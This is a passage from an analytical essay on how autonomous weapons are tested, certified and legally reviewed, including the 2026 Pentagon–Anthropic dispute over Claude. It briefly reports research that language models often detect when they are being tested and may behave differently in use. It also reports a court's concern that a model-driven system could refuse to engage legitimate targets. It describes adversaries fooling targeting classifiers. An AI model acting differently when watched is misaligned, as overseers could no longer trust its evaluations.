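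Image recognition has improved since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a force could field at the end of 2026. They are still good evidence that a change of sensor or season can cut a score by half or more. A newer figure comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Where the pilot picks the target and the software takes over for the last stretch because jamming has cut the link, this rate is evidence of accuracy, like the Tomahawk's, and does not measure how often targets are wrongly chosen.

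Statistical confidence also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter, and an enemy will try to make that assumption false. If 1 scene in 1,000 causes a mistake, the weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements only if scenes occur by chance. An enemy who discovers that scene can stage it repeatedly. In *Filling the Empty Box*, an article on meaningful human control, Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that tests with deliberately misleading inputs have produced potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily have noticed and avoided.

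Paul Scharre describes a detection system that American engineers had trained on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. These tricks made the system miss people, which is a problem for a sentry but harms no civilians. An enemy may gain more by provoking a wrongful attack, for example by putting a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar next to a clinic. Testers can employ a team to think up such tricks and can fix the weaknesses it finds, but they will not get an error rate for tricks that nobody has invented yet.

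### What simulation adds

Simulation seems like the obvious way to run 2,995 or 70,000 trials. A computer can simulate a million engagements by the radar hunter in a few days, including ones too dangerous to stage, without destroying anything.

Running a simulation more times reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the simulated world is wrong, it is wrong in every run. For example, the munition might attack the wrong object once in 100 engagements, while a simulation that leaves out airport weather radars shows only 1 mistake in 1,000. A million runs would then give a very precise estimate of the simulation's error rate, but the real rate would still be ten times higher.

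The remedy is to compare the simulation with real trials, but this again requires many trials. Suppose the Army flies 100 real trials and the munition makes no errors. That result is consistent with the simulation's error rate of 1 in 1,000, but a munition with a true error rate of 1 in 100 would still have a 37 percent chance of producing it. The check could therefore easily miss a simulation that understates the error rate by a factor of ten. Ruling out a true rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 real trials without an error.

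Simulation is more reliable for some parts of an attack than for others. Engineers understand flight, fuel and radio signals well, and can check their models against many ordinary flights. They understand much less about how a street looks through smoke or what drivers do when they hear an explosion, and a simulated enemy does only what a programmer has thought of. A rule requiring "realistic" simulation therefore leaves open how accurately these harder parts must be modeled, and diplomats in Geneva have argued over the meaning of "realistic".

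### Software that changes

Engineers change a weapon after testers have examined it, even during a test programme. If the munition makes a mistake in trial 2,000 and engineers fix the fault, the earlier trials were of software that the Army no longer intends to use. Strictly, testers should then restart the count from zero. In practice they may give the earlier trials some weight if the change was small and separate from the rest of the code. That is hard to establish for a trained classifier, because retraining it to correct one mistake can alter its response to quite different images.

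Updates in service raise the same difficulty. A force that updated its munition every month and repeated the full proof each time would need almost 36,000 faultless trials a year. It will more likely replay a library of recorded flights through the new software, which is a good way to confirm that old faults have not come back but is unlikely to reveal many new ones. Weapons that learn during use would be even harder to test, because if 100 munitions each learn separately, testers have 100 different weapons to assess. Ford says reviewers should ask whether all copies of a weapon have had the same training and whether they learn in the field.

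### Claude and "not reliable enough"

General-purpose AI models are harder to test than a classifier that only distinguishes radars from trucks, because they accept almost any input and can respond in a vast number of ways. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a trial may not behave the same way in use.

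In 2026 the reliability of such models became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

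On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops. Better test results could answer the first objection but only part of the second, which also concerns how the weapons are overseen. Deseret News (2026) quoted him as saying that the company was "not categorically against" such weapons and had offered to prototype them with the department in a sandbox, a closed test environment. He said the department wanted complete freedom from the start.

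The Pentagon did not publicly argue that Claude was reliable enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, and that Congress had passed no law on the reliability of the department's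 AI models.

The public argument was mainly about who may decide that a model is unfit for a use, the company that built it or the military that wants to use it. Amodei's statement gives no error rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot check the claim that Claude is not reliable enough. But the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the weapon, and the Pentagon has not published such figures either. The California court recorded that Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, and that Amodei had told Michael the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

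The Pentagon's position has a reasonable technical defence. A contract that permits all lawful uses does not put a weapon into service, because under the 2023 directive a weapon built around Claude would still need testing and, unless an exemption or waiver applied, senior approval. Anthropic knows how its model fails, but the armed forces know far more about the conditions in which a weapon would have to work. However, the department's testing manual excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature, so the tests that would replace the company's judgement have not yet been settled. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms, but their agreement is not evidence that their models are more reliable than Claude.

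After the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to two courts, which ruled on the government's powers and motives. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. The court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

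The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to fear a different kind of unreliability, in which a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. The judges reasoned that Anthropic could build its contractual limits into the model during training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Testers can measure such failures too, by presenting the system with many legitimate targets and counting how often it refuses.

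A missile defence that fails to fire can lead to as many deaths as one that fires at the wrong aircraft, and engineers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Suppose they make the vehicle-hunting weapon stricter, so that it attacks 70 percent of hostile vehicles instead of 90, and 0.2 percent of other vehicles instead of 1. With 10 hostile vehicles among 1,000, it now makes about 2 wrongful attacks instead of 10, but misses 3 hostile vehicles instead of 1. Tests can establish these numbers, but someone still has to decide which setting is better, and the answer will differ between a ship under missile attack and a patrol near a village.

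### Getting round the limits

A force can reduce the testing a weapon needs by approving it for fewer conditions. If the radar hunter has to recognise 6 models of radar in 4 kinds of terrain and 5 kinds of weather, by day and by night, there are 240 combinations. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100 in each of them takes almost 72,000 faultless trials. If the Army approves it for only one model of radar, in open desert and clear weather, day and night are the only 2 combinations left, and the number of trials falls to 598. Narrow operating conditions also address the problems of unfamiliar scenes and changed surroundings, but they make the weapon less useful. Ford recommends that reviewers state the circumstances for which they approve a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept lighter human control over purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome, but treat loitering and learning as reasons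 for more control, because both make a weapon less predictable. By that standard, Harpy's long search is a reason for more control. Narrow approval also works only if something keeps the weapon within its limits. Engineers can program a boundary on a map quite easily, but the weapon cannot measure what share of the vehicles below are hostile.

Testing components separately reduces the number of trials needed. The radar hunter attacks wrongly only if its seeker accepts the wrong signal and its camera then confirms the mistake. If the seeker errs once in 100 cases and the camera once in 50, and the errors are independent, the weapon attacks wrongly once in 5,000 cases. Testers can support the two component rates with 299 and 149 faultless trials, although their confidence that both hold at once is somewhat below 95 percent. Testing the whole weapon to the same combined rate would take almost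 15,000 trials. The shorter method works only if the errors are independent, and that assumption can easily fail. In the Tornado accident, the missing IFF reply affected both the computer's classification and the crew's check. If an airport weather radar resembles a military one on camera as well as on the radio, the camera may confirm half of the seeker's mistakes, which would raise the rate of wrong attacks to 1 in 200.

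Formal proof can replace trials for some properties. Engineers describe a requirement in mathematical terms and prove that the program meets it for every possible input, including rare cases that thousands of trials might miss. They could prove, for example, that the munition's software never orders a dive while the navigation system places it outside the search area. This would not prove that the navigation system is right, and an enemy can mislead it with false satellite signals. Nobody can prove that a weapon never attacks a hospital ship, because nobody can define a hospital ship precisely in terms of a camera's numerical output. Proofs exist for image classifiers, but they typically show that small changes to a given picture will not change the answer, without showing that the answer is correct.

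Monitoring weapons in use is the main protection against errors caused by updates and gradual changes in the surroundings. Ford wants reviewers to periodically re-examine autonomous weapons, using performance reports. But a munition that destroys itself leaves little evidence, so the force may never learn what it hit. Rare errors also take a long time to show up. If an update doubles the error rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a force that fires 100 munitions a month can expect only one extra mistake in ten months. By then it may have installed several more updates, and the mistake may have killed people.

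Staged fielding lets a force collect evidence from real use before it accepts the full risk. At first the software might fly on crewed aircraft and record which radars it would have attacked, while the crews make the decisions. If analysts can later identify each object, the Army can compare its simulations with real scenes and measure the human error rate in the same conditions as the weapon's. It could then allow attacks over open sea with no civilian shipping nearby, where an error rate known only to be below 1 in 100 might be tolerable, and move closer to the coast once it has evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. There may not be time for this in a war. The early stages also let the enemy study the weapon, and an enemy who finds a good way to fool it has a strong reason to hold that back until the force depends on the weapon.

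## What the law requires before and during an attack

Commanders cannot keep everyone else out of a munition's approved area, even if they can keep the munition inside it. Narrow operating conditions protect civilians only while somebody checks that the conditions still hold. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 member states, obliges states to examine new weapons before using them and obliges the people behind each attack to take precautions. The strong legal claim for certification is that commanders need only use a certified weapon within its operating conditions. This claim holds only if examining a weapon beforehand can fulfil the duty to take precautions in each attack.

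### Two duties in one treaty

Article 36 of the Protocol requires legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts one must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

Under the precautions in Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch the attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended. The treaty does not specify who must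 do this, so the duty covers the people carrying out the attack as well as those who planned it.

| | Legal review (Article 36) | Precautions in attack (Article 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The state | The people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack |
| When | During study, development, purchase or adoption, and again after a significant change | From planning until the weapon strikes |
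| Question | Would normal use of this weapon be unlawful in some or all circumstances? | Is this attack lawful, in this place and at this time? |
| Information | Test results, technical data and the expected use | Whatever is reasonably available about the target, the civilians nearby and the weapon |

### The bus at 14:20

In an invented example, an army owns a munition that circles over a road, looks for armoured troop carriers and dives at the first one its software recognises. It sends video to an operator, who can call off the dive. Eighteen months ago, a defence ministry lawyer approved it for roads without civilian traffic and for searches of up to an hour. A week ago, the army closed a road to civilians. At 14:00 a commander releases one of the munitions over a six-kilometre stretch of that road, where six troop carriers have stopped. At 14:10 a bridge on another road collapses, and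 at 14:20 a bus carrying 30 civilians enters the closed stretch. At 40 kilometres an hour, the bus needs nine minutes to get through.

The software may mistake the bus for a troop carrier, or the munition may correctly dive at a troop carrier just as the bus passes. Testing can help make the first error rare, but it does much less to prevent the second danger, because a weapon with perfect recognition could still strike a troop carrier when the bus is close by. Whether that strike would be lawful depends on how many people are on the bus and how badly the army needs to destroy that troop carrier. The testers could not have known these facts.

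The lawyer knew how the munition had performed in trials, the size of its blast and how long it could stay in the air. She knew, say, that it attacked 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it encountered. She could not know about this bus, and the law did not require her to. The legal scholar Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. She had to identify the circumstances in which using the munition would be unlawful and attach conditions that excluded them, so she limited it to roads without civilian traffic.

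The commander could learn much more about the road by sending a reconnaissance drone along it, asking whether the roadblocks were still in place and checking where the nearest villagers had gone. In *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) treat such checks as compulsory when practicable. In their view, a commander may not rely on an autonomous weapon alone to identify targets if another source would measurably improve identification, unless using that source would put it at too much risk or other operations need it more.

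He also had to think about what might change after 14:00. Suppose that the road had been open, and that patrols had counted about one civilian vehicle every three hours, at random times. The chance that at least one would appear during an hour's search would then be

1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percent. The commander could hardly call such a vehicle unforeseeable, and the lawyer's approval would arguably not have covered the road at all. If he had cut the search to ten minutes, the chance would have fallen to about 5 percent. The Protocol sets no figure at which a risk becomes foreseeable, but a shorter search is clearly a precaution in its own right. In the original example, with the road closed and the bridge still standing, he had probably done enough by 14:00.

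The operator sees the bus on her screen at 14:20. She can see that the facts behind the commander's decision have changed, so she should suspend the attack, at least until the bus has passed through. The pause takes up nine minutes of the hour-long search and leaves 31. The lawyer's approval does not permit her to carry on, because the munition is now outside its approved conditions even though nobody has moved it.

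If she is watching four munitions at once and misses the bus, it is harder to say who failed. The law asks her only for what is feasible, but the commander chose to give her four screens, and that choice was part of his own precautions. (Whether a court could punish either of them is a separate question.)

### When nobody can see the bus

Now suppose that the munition, like Harpy, has no video link. Nobody would see the bus or be able to stop the dive. Article 57 requires someone to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. Read literally, this would let an army avoid the duty by using weapons that show their operators nothing.

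The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, closes this gap by treating the attack as starting at 14:00. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. If the attack began only when the munition selected the bus, at 14:24 for instance, nobody would be deciding on an attack at that moment, and the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would apply to nobody. The ICRC finds support in the rules on mines, another weapon that its victims set off. Under a 1996 protocol, several rules that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

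In the ICRC's view, the commander must therefore judge at 14:00 every strike the munition could make anywhere in its area during the hour, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do that for a large area full of different vehicles, so the ICRC concludes that users must strictly limit the targets, area and duration. In an example similar to the bus, it says that releasing a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

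According to the ICRC, an army also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that its autonomous weapon made the precaution impossible, if another weapon would have allowed it. A commander who has one munition with a video link and one without may therefore have to use the first. Technical safeguards, such as a timer that switches the munition off, do not fulfil the duty to take precautions by themselves, because a person still has to judge whether they are enough for the particular attack. Instructions given beforehand do not fulfil it either. The ICRC infers this from the duty to cancel an attack, which would have little purpose if approval before launch were sufficient. This argument is strong, and it limits what control written in advance, as McFarland describes it, can achieve.

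Other parts of the paper are more open to dispute. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and presents its own answer as a submission. Its demand that all possible strikes comply with the law would be impossible to meet if it required certainty. Its qualification about foreseeable changes makes the demand workable, but also less strict than it appears. Nobody could have foreseen that the bridge would collapse, so the commander might have complied even if the munition had killed everyone on the bus.

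The ICRC also wants a new treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to places without civilians and require effective supervision. It says these limits are grounded in existing law but accepts that states disagree about what that law requires. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged governments to start negotiating such a treaty in 2027.

### Relying on the machine within limits

Schmitt and Thurnher reject a ban on autonomous weapons, but they keep legal responsibility with people. Those who program the weapon, launch it into a particular environment or revise its instructions remotely remain fully responsible for proportionality. They have to consider both what the system can do and where it will operate. Test results are the main evidence of what it can do, so commanders have good reason to use them. Schmitt and Thurnher also require commanders to act reasonably, not perfectly. A commander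 who relies on a well-tested munition on a road he has checked may therefore act lawfully even if the munition makes a mistake.

They are much more willing than the ICRC to let software make parts of the legal judgement. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a standard method that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and how likely people are to be inside, and a computer could make the same estimate. Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the situation. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gives a greater advantage than destroying one far from the front.

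Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a person could set a limit on civilian harm in advance, and consider one civilian per tank generally reasonable in intense fighting. If the limit is too high for the day's conditions, the commander does not use the weapon. Later systems might let operators change the limit remotely, or might raise it automatically when they detect several tanks together. Engineers could also program a weapon to hold fire when doubt about a target exceeds a set level, and operators could adjust that level during the attack if they received reports of displaced civilians in the area.

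With a limit of one civilian, the munition should not strike a troop carrier next to a bus with 30 people aboard. Testers can check this by driving a bus past a suitable target. But the limit works only if the software recognises the bus. If the software mistakes the bus for a troop carrier, it counts no civilians and the munition dives. One error then defeats both safeguards, much as it did in the Tornado accident.

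An object can become a military target because of how people are using it, and stop being one when that use ends. If soldiers requisition the bus to reach the front, their enemy may attack it only while they are using it this way. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the bus has the same shape after the soldiers get off. For this reason, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that people also judge such things roughly, under a standard that allows them a fairly broad margin. That is a fair defence of a preset number for tanks on an empty road, but a weak one for buses and utility trucks, because the munition may lack the information a person would use.

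The two positions are often close in practice. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a place without civilians, but its users must be able to confine it to that place, and arguably to a set period, because few places stay free of civilians. They also think the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, succeed as often and not significantly endanger its operator. Under that rule, a commander with both versions of the munition should choose the one with the video link, as the ICRC would also advise. If the enemy is jamming the link, however, the version without one may be the only one that works, and Schmitt and Thurnher would let the commander use it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

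They believed the weapons they were writing about existed only as designs, though Harpy already made that doubtful. Their account of the law holds up better than their confidence in preset limits, which no combat record supported at the time.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of his 2022 article, McFarland argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they would normally have under the law of war, though the law does not prescribe any particular kind of intervention. For this they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does. He doesn't demand constant control, because armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer and mines that nobody watches. He describes the task as managing risk by watching for developments that make an unlawful attack too likely and responding to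 them.

This test explains why a video link matters more for some weapons than for others. A bus is unlikely to appear during a missile's 40-second flight but could easily appear during an hour's search. Better testing can reduce the need for supervision, because a weapon that rarely mistakes buses for troop carriers adds less risk, though supervision is still needed where the surroundings may change. McFarland acknowledges that it is harder to say how much intervention is enough, and he gives no measure of it in his summary.

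### Whether approval can replace precautions

All of these lawyers hold that the people who launch an attack have duties even when the weapon has passed its review. The best argument for treating approval as sufficient is that the law requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning practicable ones. When a missile is 30 seconds from a warship in open sea, the captain cannot inspect it before the ship's automatic gun fires. The only evidence he can get is the gun's test record, its approval and the empty stretch of sea.

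Even then, the captain has to check that the sea is empty before he switches the gun on, and switch it off if a ferry approaches. Certification can't replace either step, so the strong legal claim for it is wrong. But a weaker claim is sound: a commander who uses a weapon within its approved conditions may normally rely on its tested behaviour without repeating the tests. He still has to find out whether those conditions are met and likely to last. The captain may only need to glance at the radar to do this, but it is most of what the commander on the road has to do.

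Good precautions also cannot replace a legal review. If the army had never reviewed the munition and it struck only troop carriers, each attack might have been lawful, but a state that had joined the Protocol would still have broken its duty to review the weapon.

### What reviewers could ask about control

The duty to review weapons overlaps with the duty to take precautions, because reviewers must test a weapon against every rule of international law that binds their state, including Article 57. Buchan argues that they should therefore ask whether a weapon makes it harder for commanders to take precautions. A lawyer reviewing the munition that has no video link would have to consider where its users could still meet their duties, and might approve it for use in an empty minefield but not on any road.

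The campaign group Article 36 wants reviewers to go further. In 2017 it saw two camps in the talks in Geneva. One wanted a new legal duty to keep weapons under human control, and the other thought that national legal reviews were enough. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes combining them, so that states would accept the new duty and reviewers would check whether each weapon allowed people to meet it. The paper suggests questions such as these:

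- Which other objects, including people, match the description of the target that the weapon uses?
- Can the commander limit the area and duration enough to judge the attacks that may follow?
- What does the weapon report back, and is this enough for a decision about whether to continue?
- Can the commander switch it off or change its settings after activation?

If a weapon searches for "vehicles" rather than one model of troop carrier, its users may have to limit it to a smaller area and a shorter search. The group also wants a new review when engineers connect existing parts in a new way, for example when a drone that received commands from a person starts receiving them from a separate targeting computer.

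Even so, Article 36 would not rely on reviews alone, because reviewers apply existing law, which the group thinks does not protect the human role well enough. It expects autonomy to encourage states to stretch terms such as "attack", so that a single "attack" might cover an hour's search and a dozen strikes. Those who rely on existing law can reasonably answer that a thorough reviewer should already be asking most of the group's questions, since McFarland derives the need for information and intervention from existing duties. A new duty would mainly help where reviewers are not thorough or states read existing duties narrowly. Even with such a duty, two lawyers could give the same answers about a munition and still disagree about whether to approve it, because the group's questions do not specify how much control is enough.

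### Legal review in practice

The United States and Israel build autonomous weapons but have not joined the Protocol, so its review duty does not bind them. Buchan reports that the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law (unwritten rules that also bind states outside a treaty) requires it to. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them an obligation. Schmitt and Thurnher regard the precautions in Article 57 as customary law. If they are right, an American commander has a legal duty to take those precautions, while his own department could change the weapon review by rewriting its policy.

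The ICRC has argued that a duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, under which all states promise to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks this promise requires states to review a weapon before they field it, but not while they study or develop it, and that the review only has to check whether the weapon complies with the law of war.

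Many states that have accepted the duty probably ignore it. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews. If that number includes the United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, at most 17 of its more than 170 members were known to comply, about one in ten. Some others may review weapons without disclosing it. The estimate is also seven years old, so it shows a long-standing problem more reliably than it shows today's exact number.

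When states do review weapons, secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a review was rigorous or a formality. Australia published a guide to its procedure in 2024, and France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures. Such openness helps other states set up reviews, but it does not reveal what the lawyers decided about a particular weapon or whether anyone overruled them.

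The treaty does not specify who should conduct a review. A state may appoint a permanent committee or a single official, and even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can conduct one. Buchan doubts that commanders would usually have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the manufacturer's view or another government's review. A party to the Protocol that bought Harpy, for example, would have to examine the weapon itself.

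Lawyers depend heavily on engineers. They have to understand how developers trained the software and what the test results mean, though they don't need to be able to write it themselves. Buchan warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". For example, if the munition ignored all 300 buses in its trials, that might be because every bus was white. The lawyer would have to know enough to ask the engineers about the colour, and they would have to be able to answer.

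Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts. If they cannot show that a system is predictable, explainable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it. The ICRC is stricter and considers weapons indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand or predict them. Ministries may find it hard to accept a restriction or rejection after years of spending on a weapon, which is a good reason to begin the review while engineers can still change the design.

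Lawyers also disagree about how often to repeat a review. Buchan would require a new one only after a material change, such as letting defensive software pursue an enemy into the enemy's own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The ICRC wants a new review whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A munition with monthly software updates could need one review or twelve a year, depending on the rule.

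Software that only recommends targets may not get a legal review. Buchan argues that systems such as Lavender are "means of warfare", which the Protocol also covers, because they help people decide whom to attack. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so similar American software might not need a review unless it formed part of a weapon.

Reviewers can influence a particular attack most by passing their conditions on to the people who carry it out. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. He proposes that the reviewer turn these results into a checklist for commanders. Australia's procedure allows lawyers to attach such considerations to their approval of a weapon, and armed forces can write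 them into the rules of engagement. An operator who had the reviewer's two conditions (no civilian traffic and no more than an hour) in front of her would have known at 14:20 that her munition was no longer approved for that road.

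## Responsibility and the moral objection to machine decisions

Suppose the operator watching four screens had failed to notice the bus, and the munition had killed all 30 people aboard. Officials had certified the weapon, a lawyer had reviewed it, and a commander had launched it over a road that his army had closed. Nobody meant to kill civilians. Cummings hopes certification will make engineers and military decision makers more accountable for such deaths, and many of her opponents want an operator in place for the same reason. Either way, a prosecutor or a bereaved family would need different proof against each person involved, and might find none against some of them.

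### The operator and the commander

The International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they did so intentionally. In general, its statute requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". An operator who overlooks a bus doesn't mean to harm its passengers or know that she will. If she had recognised the bus and let the weapon dive anyway, a prosecutor would have had a case.

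The US military made a similar distinction after one of its gunships attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, and the general commanding US Central Command said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

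Some judges have not required intent for a conviction. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo and held that recklessness could be enough. By that standard, a commander who releases the munition over a busy road without checking for traffic may be guilty, while one who closed the road and checked it is not.

Good testing can make blame harder to assign, because it shows roughly how many mistakes a weapon will make but not which launches will cause them. If a civilian vehicle strays onto a closed road in 1 search out of 10, and the munition attacks 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it encounters, then 1 search in 1,000 ends in a wrongful attack. An army that launches 3,000 munitions a year should expect about three such attacks, but each launch carries a risk of only 1 in 1,000, which a criminal court is unlikely to call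 reckless. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Prosecutors could also use command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so it is easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by someone under the commander. An operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one, and a munition cannot commit one because it is not a person. Buchan and another legal scholar, Nicholas Tsagourias, have proposed a form of commander liability for autonomous cyber weapons, but no international court has applied the doctrine to a weapon.

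Armed forces can also court-martial people for neglecting their duty, without proving that they intended harm. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, only one person stood trial, an officer aboard the AWACS, and the court-martial acquitted him.

### The officials who approved the weapon

The certifying officials may have known what no individual commander could see, that about three attacks a year would go wrong. One could argue that they knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But they did not direct any attack, and the same is true of anyone who approves a new artillery shell. A war crime must also be connected with an armed conflict, and the officials may have signed years before the war began. (McFarland and Tim McCormack examined in 2014 whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes.)

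Officials who hid bad test results would face more legal risk, mostly under domestic laws on fraud and false statements. A certificate therefore puts people who lie about a weapon at legal risk, but it creates much less risk for people who honestly set the standard too low, particularly if their rules, like the Pentagon's, require only "sufficient confidence".

### The state

In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whether the operator, the commander or a serving programmer made the mistake. A claimant does not normally have to prove what anyone intended.

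A claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. The state could argue that an honest mistake breaks no rule if its commander had taken every feasible precaution, though lawyers disagree about that argument. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a regime of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime.

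States sometimes pay compensation without accepting a legal obligation to do so. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1999 it agreed to pay $4.5 million for the people killed and injured in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In both cases a government negotiated on the victims' behalf, and the Iranian families waited more than seven years. Families usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts over what its forces did in a war, so they may get nothing if their own government is weak or indifferent.

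### The manufacturer

Cummings's most concrete proposal, made in Technology and Society, is to end US weapon makers' indemnity against battlefield accidents. Their protection comes largely from two court decisions with different reasoning.

The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, decided in 1988, concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash in training. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, although the government's contract required exactly that. The justices held that state law cannot make a company liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

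1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States of the dangers it knew about and the government did not.

The justices reasoned that choosing a military design is the government's own decision, for which nobody can sue it, and that suits against the company would undermine this protection. They contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The air conditioner's maker can obey both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it has no special defence.

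A weapon with trained software could fall on either side of that line. If the army's contract only requires the munition to attack fewer than 1 percent of civilian vehicles and leaves the training to the company, the software resembles the air conditioner. If officials examine and approve the training data, the list of target types and the confidence level at which the munition dives, it resembles the hatch. Thorough certification could therefore strengthen the manufacturer's defence, which is the opposite of what Cummings wants. The third condition supports her aim, however, because a company that conceals a known weakness loses the defence. It is also unclear whether courts would treat bad training data as a design defect or a manufacturing defect. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that lower courts had struggled with whether Boyle covers manufacturing defects as well as design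 defects.

The other decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), arose from Flight 655 itself. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government for negligence and the companies behind Aegis for design defects. The judges rejected the argument that a military operation was beyond their power to review, but they upheld the dismissal of both claims. The statute that allows people to sue the government for negligence has an exception for combat in time of war. The judges held that the exception applied even though Congress had declared no war, and that it made no difference whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb. They also held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. Suits against the manufacturers would have created that duty indirectly.

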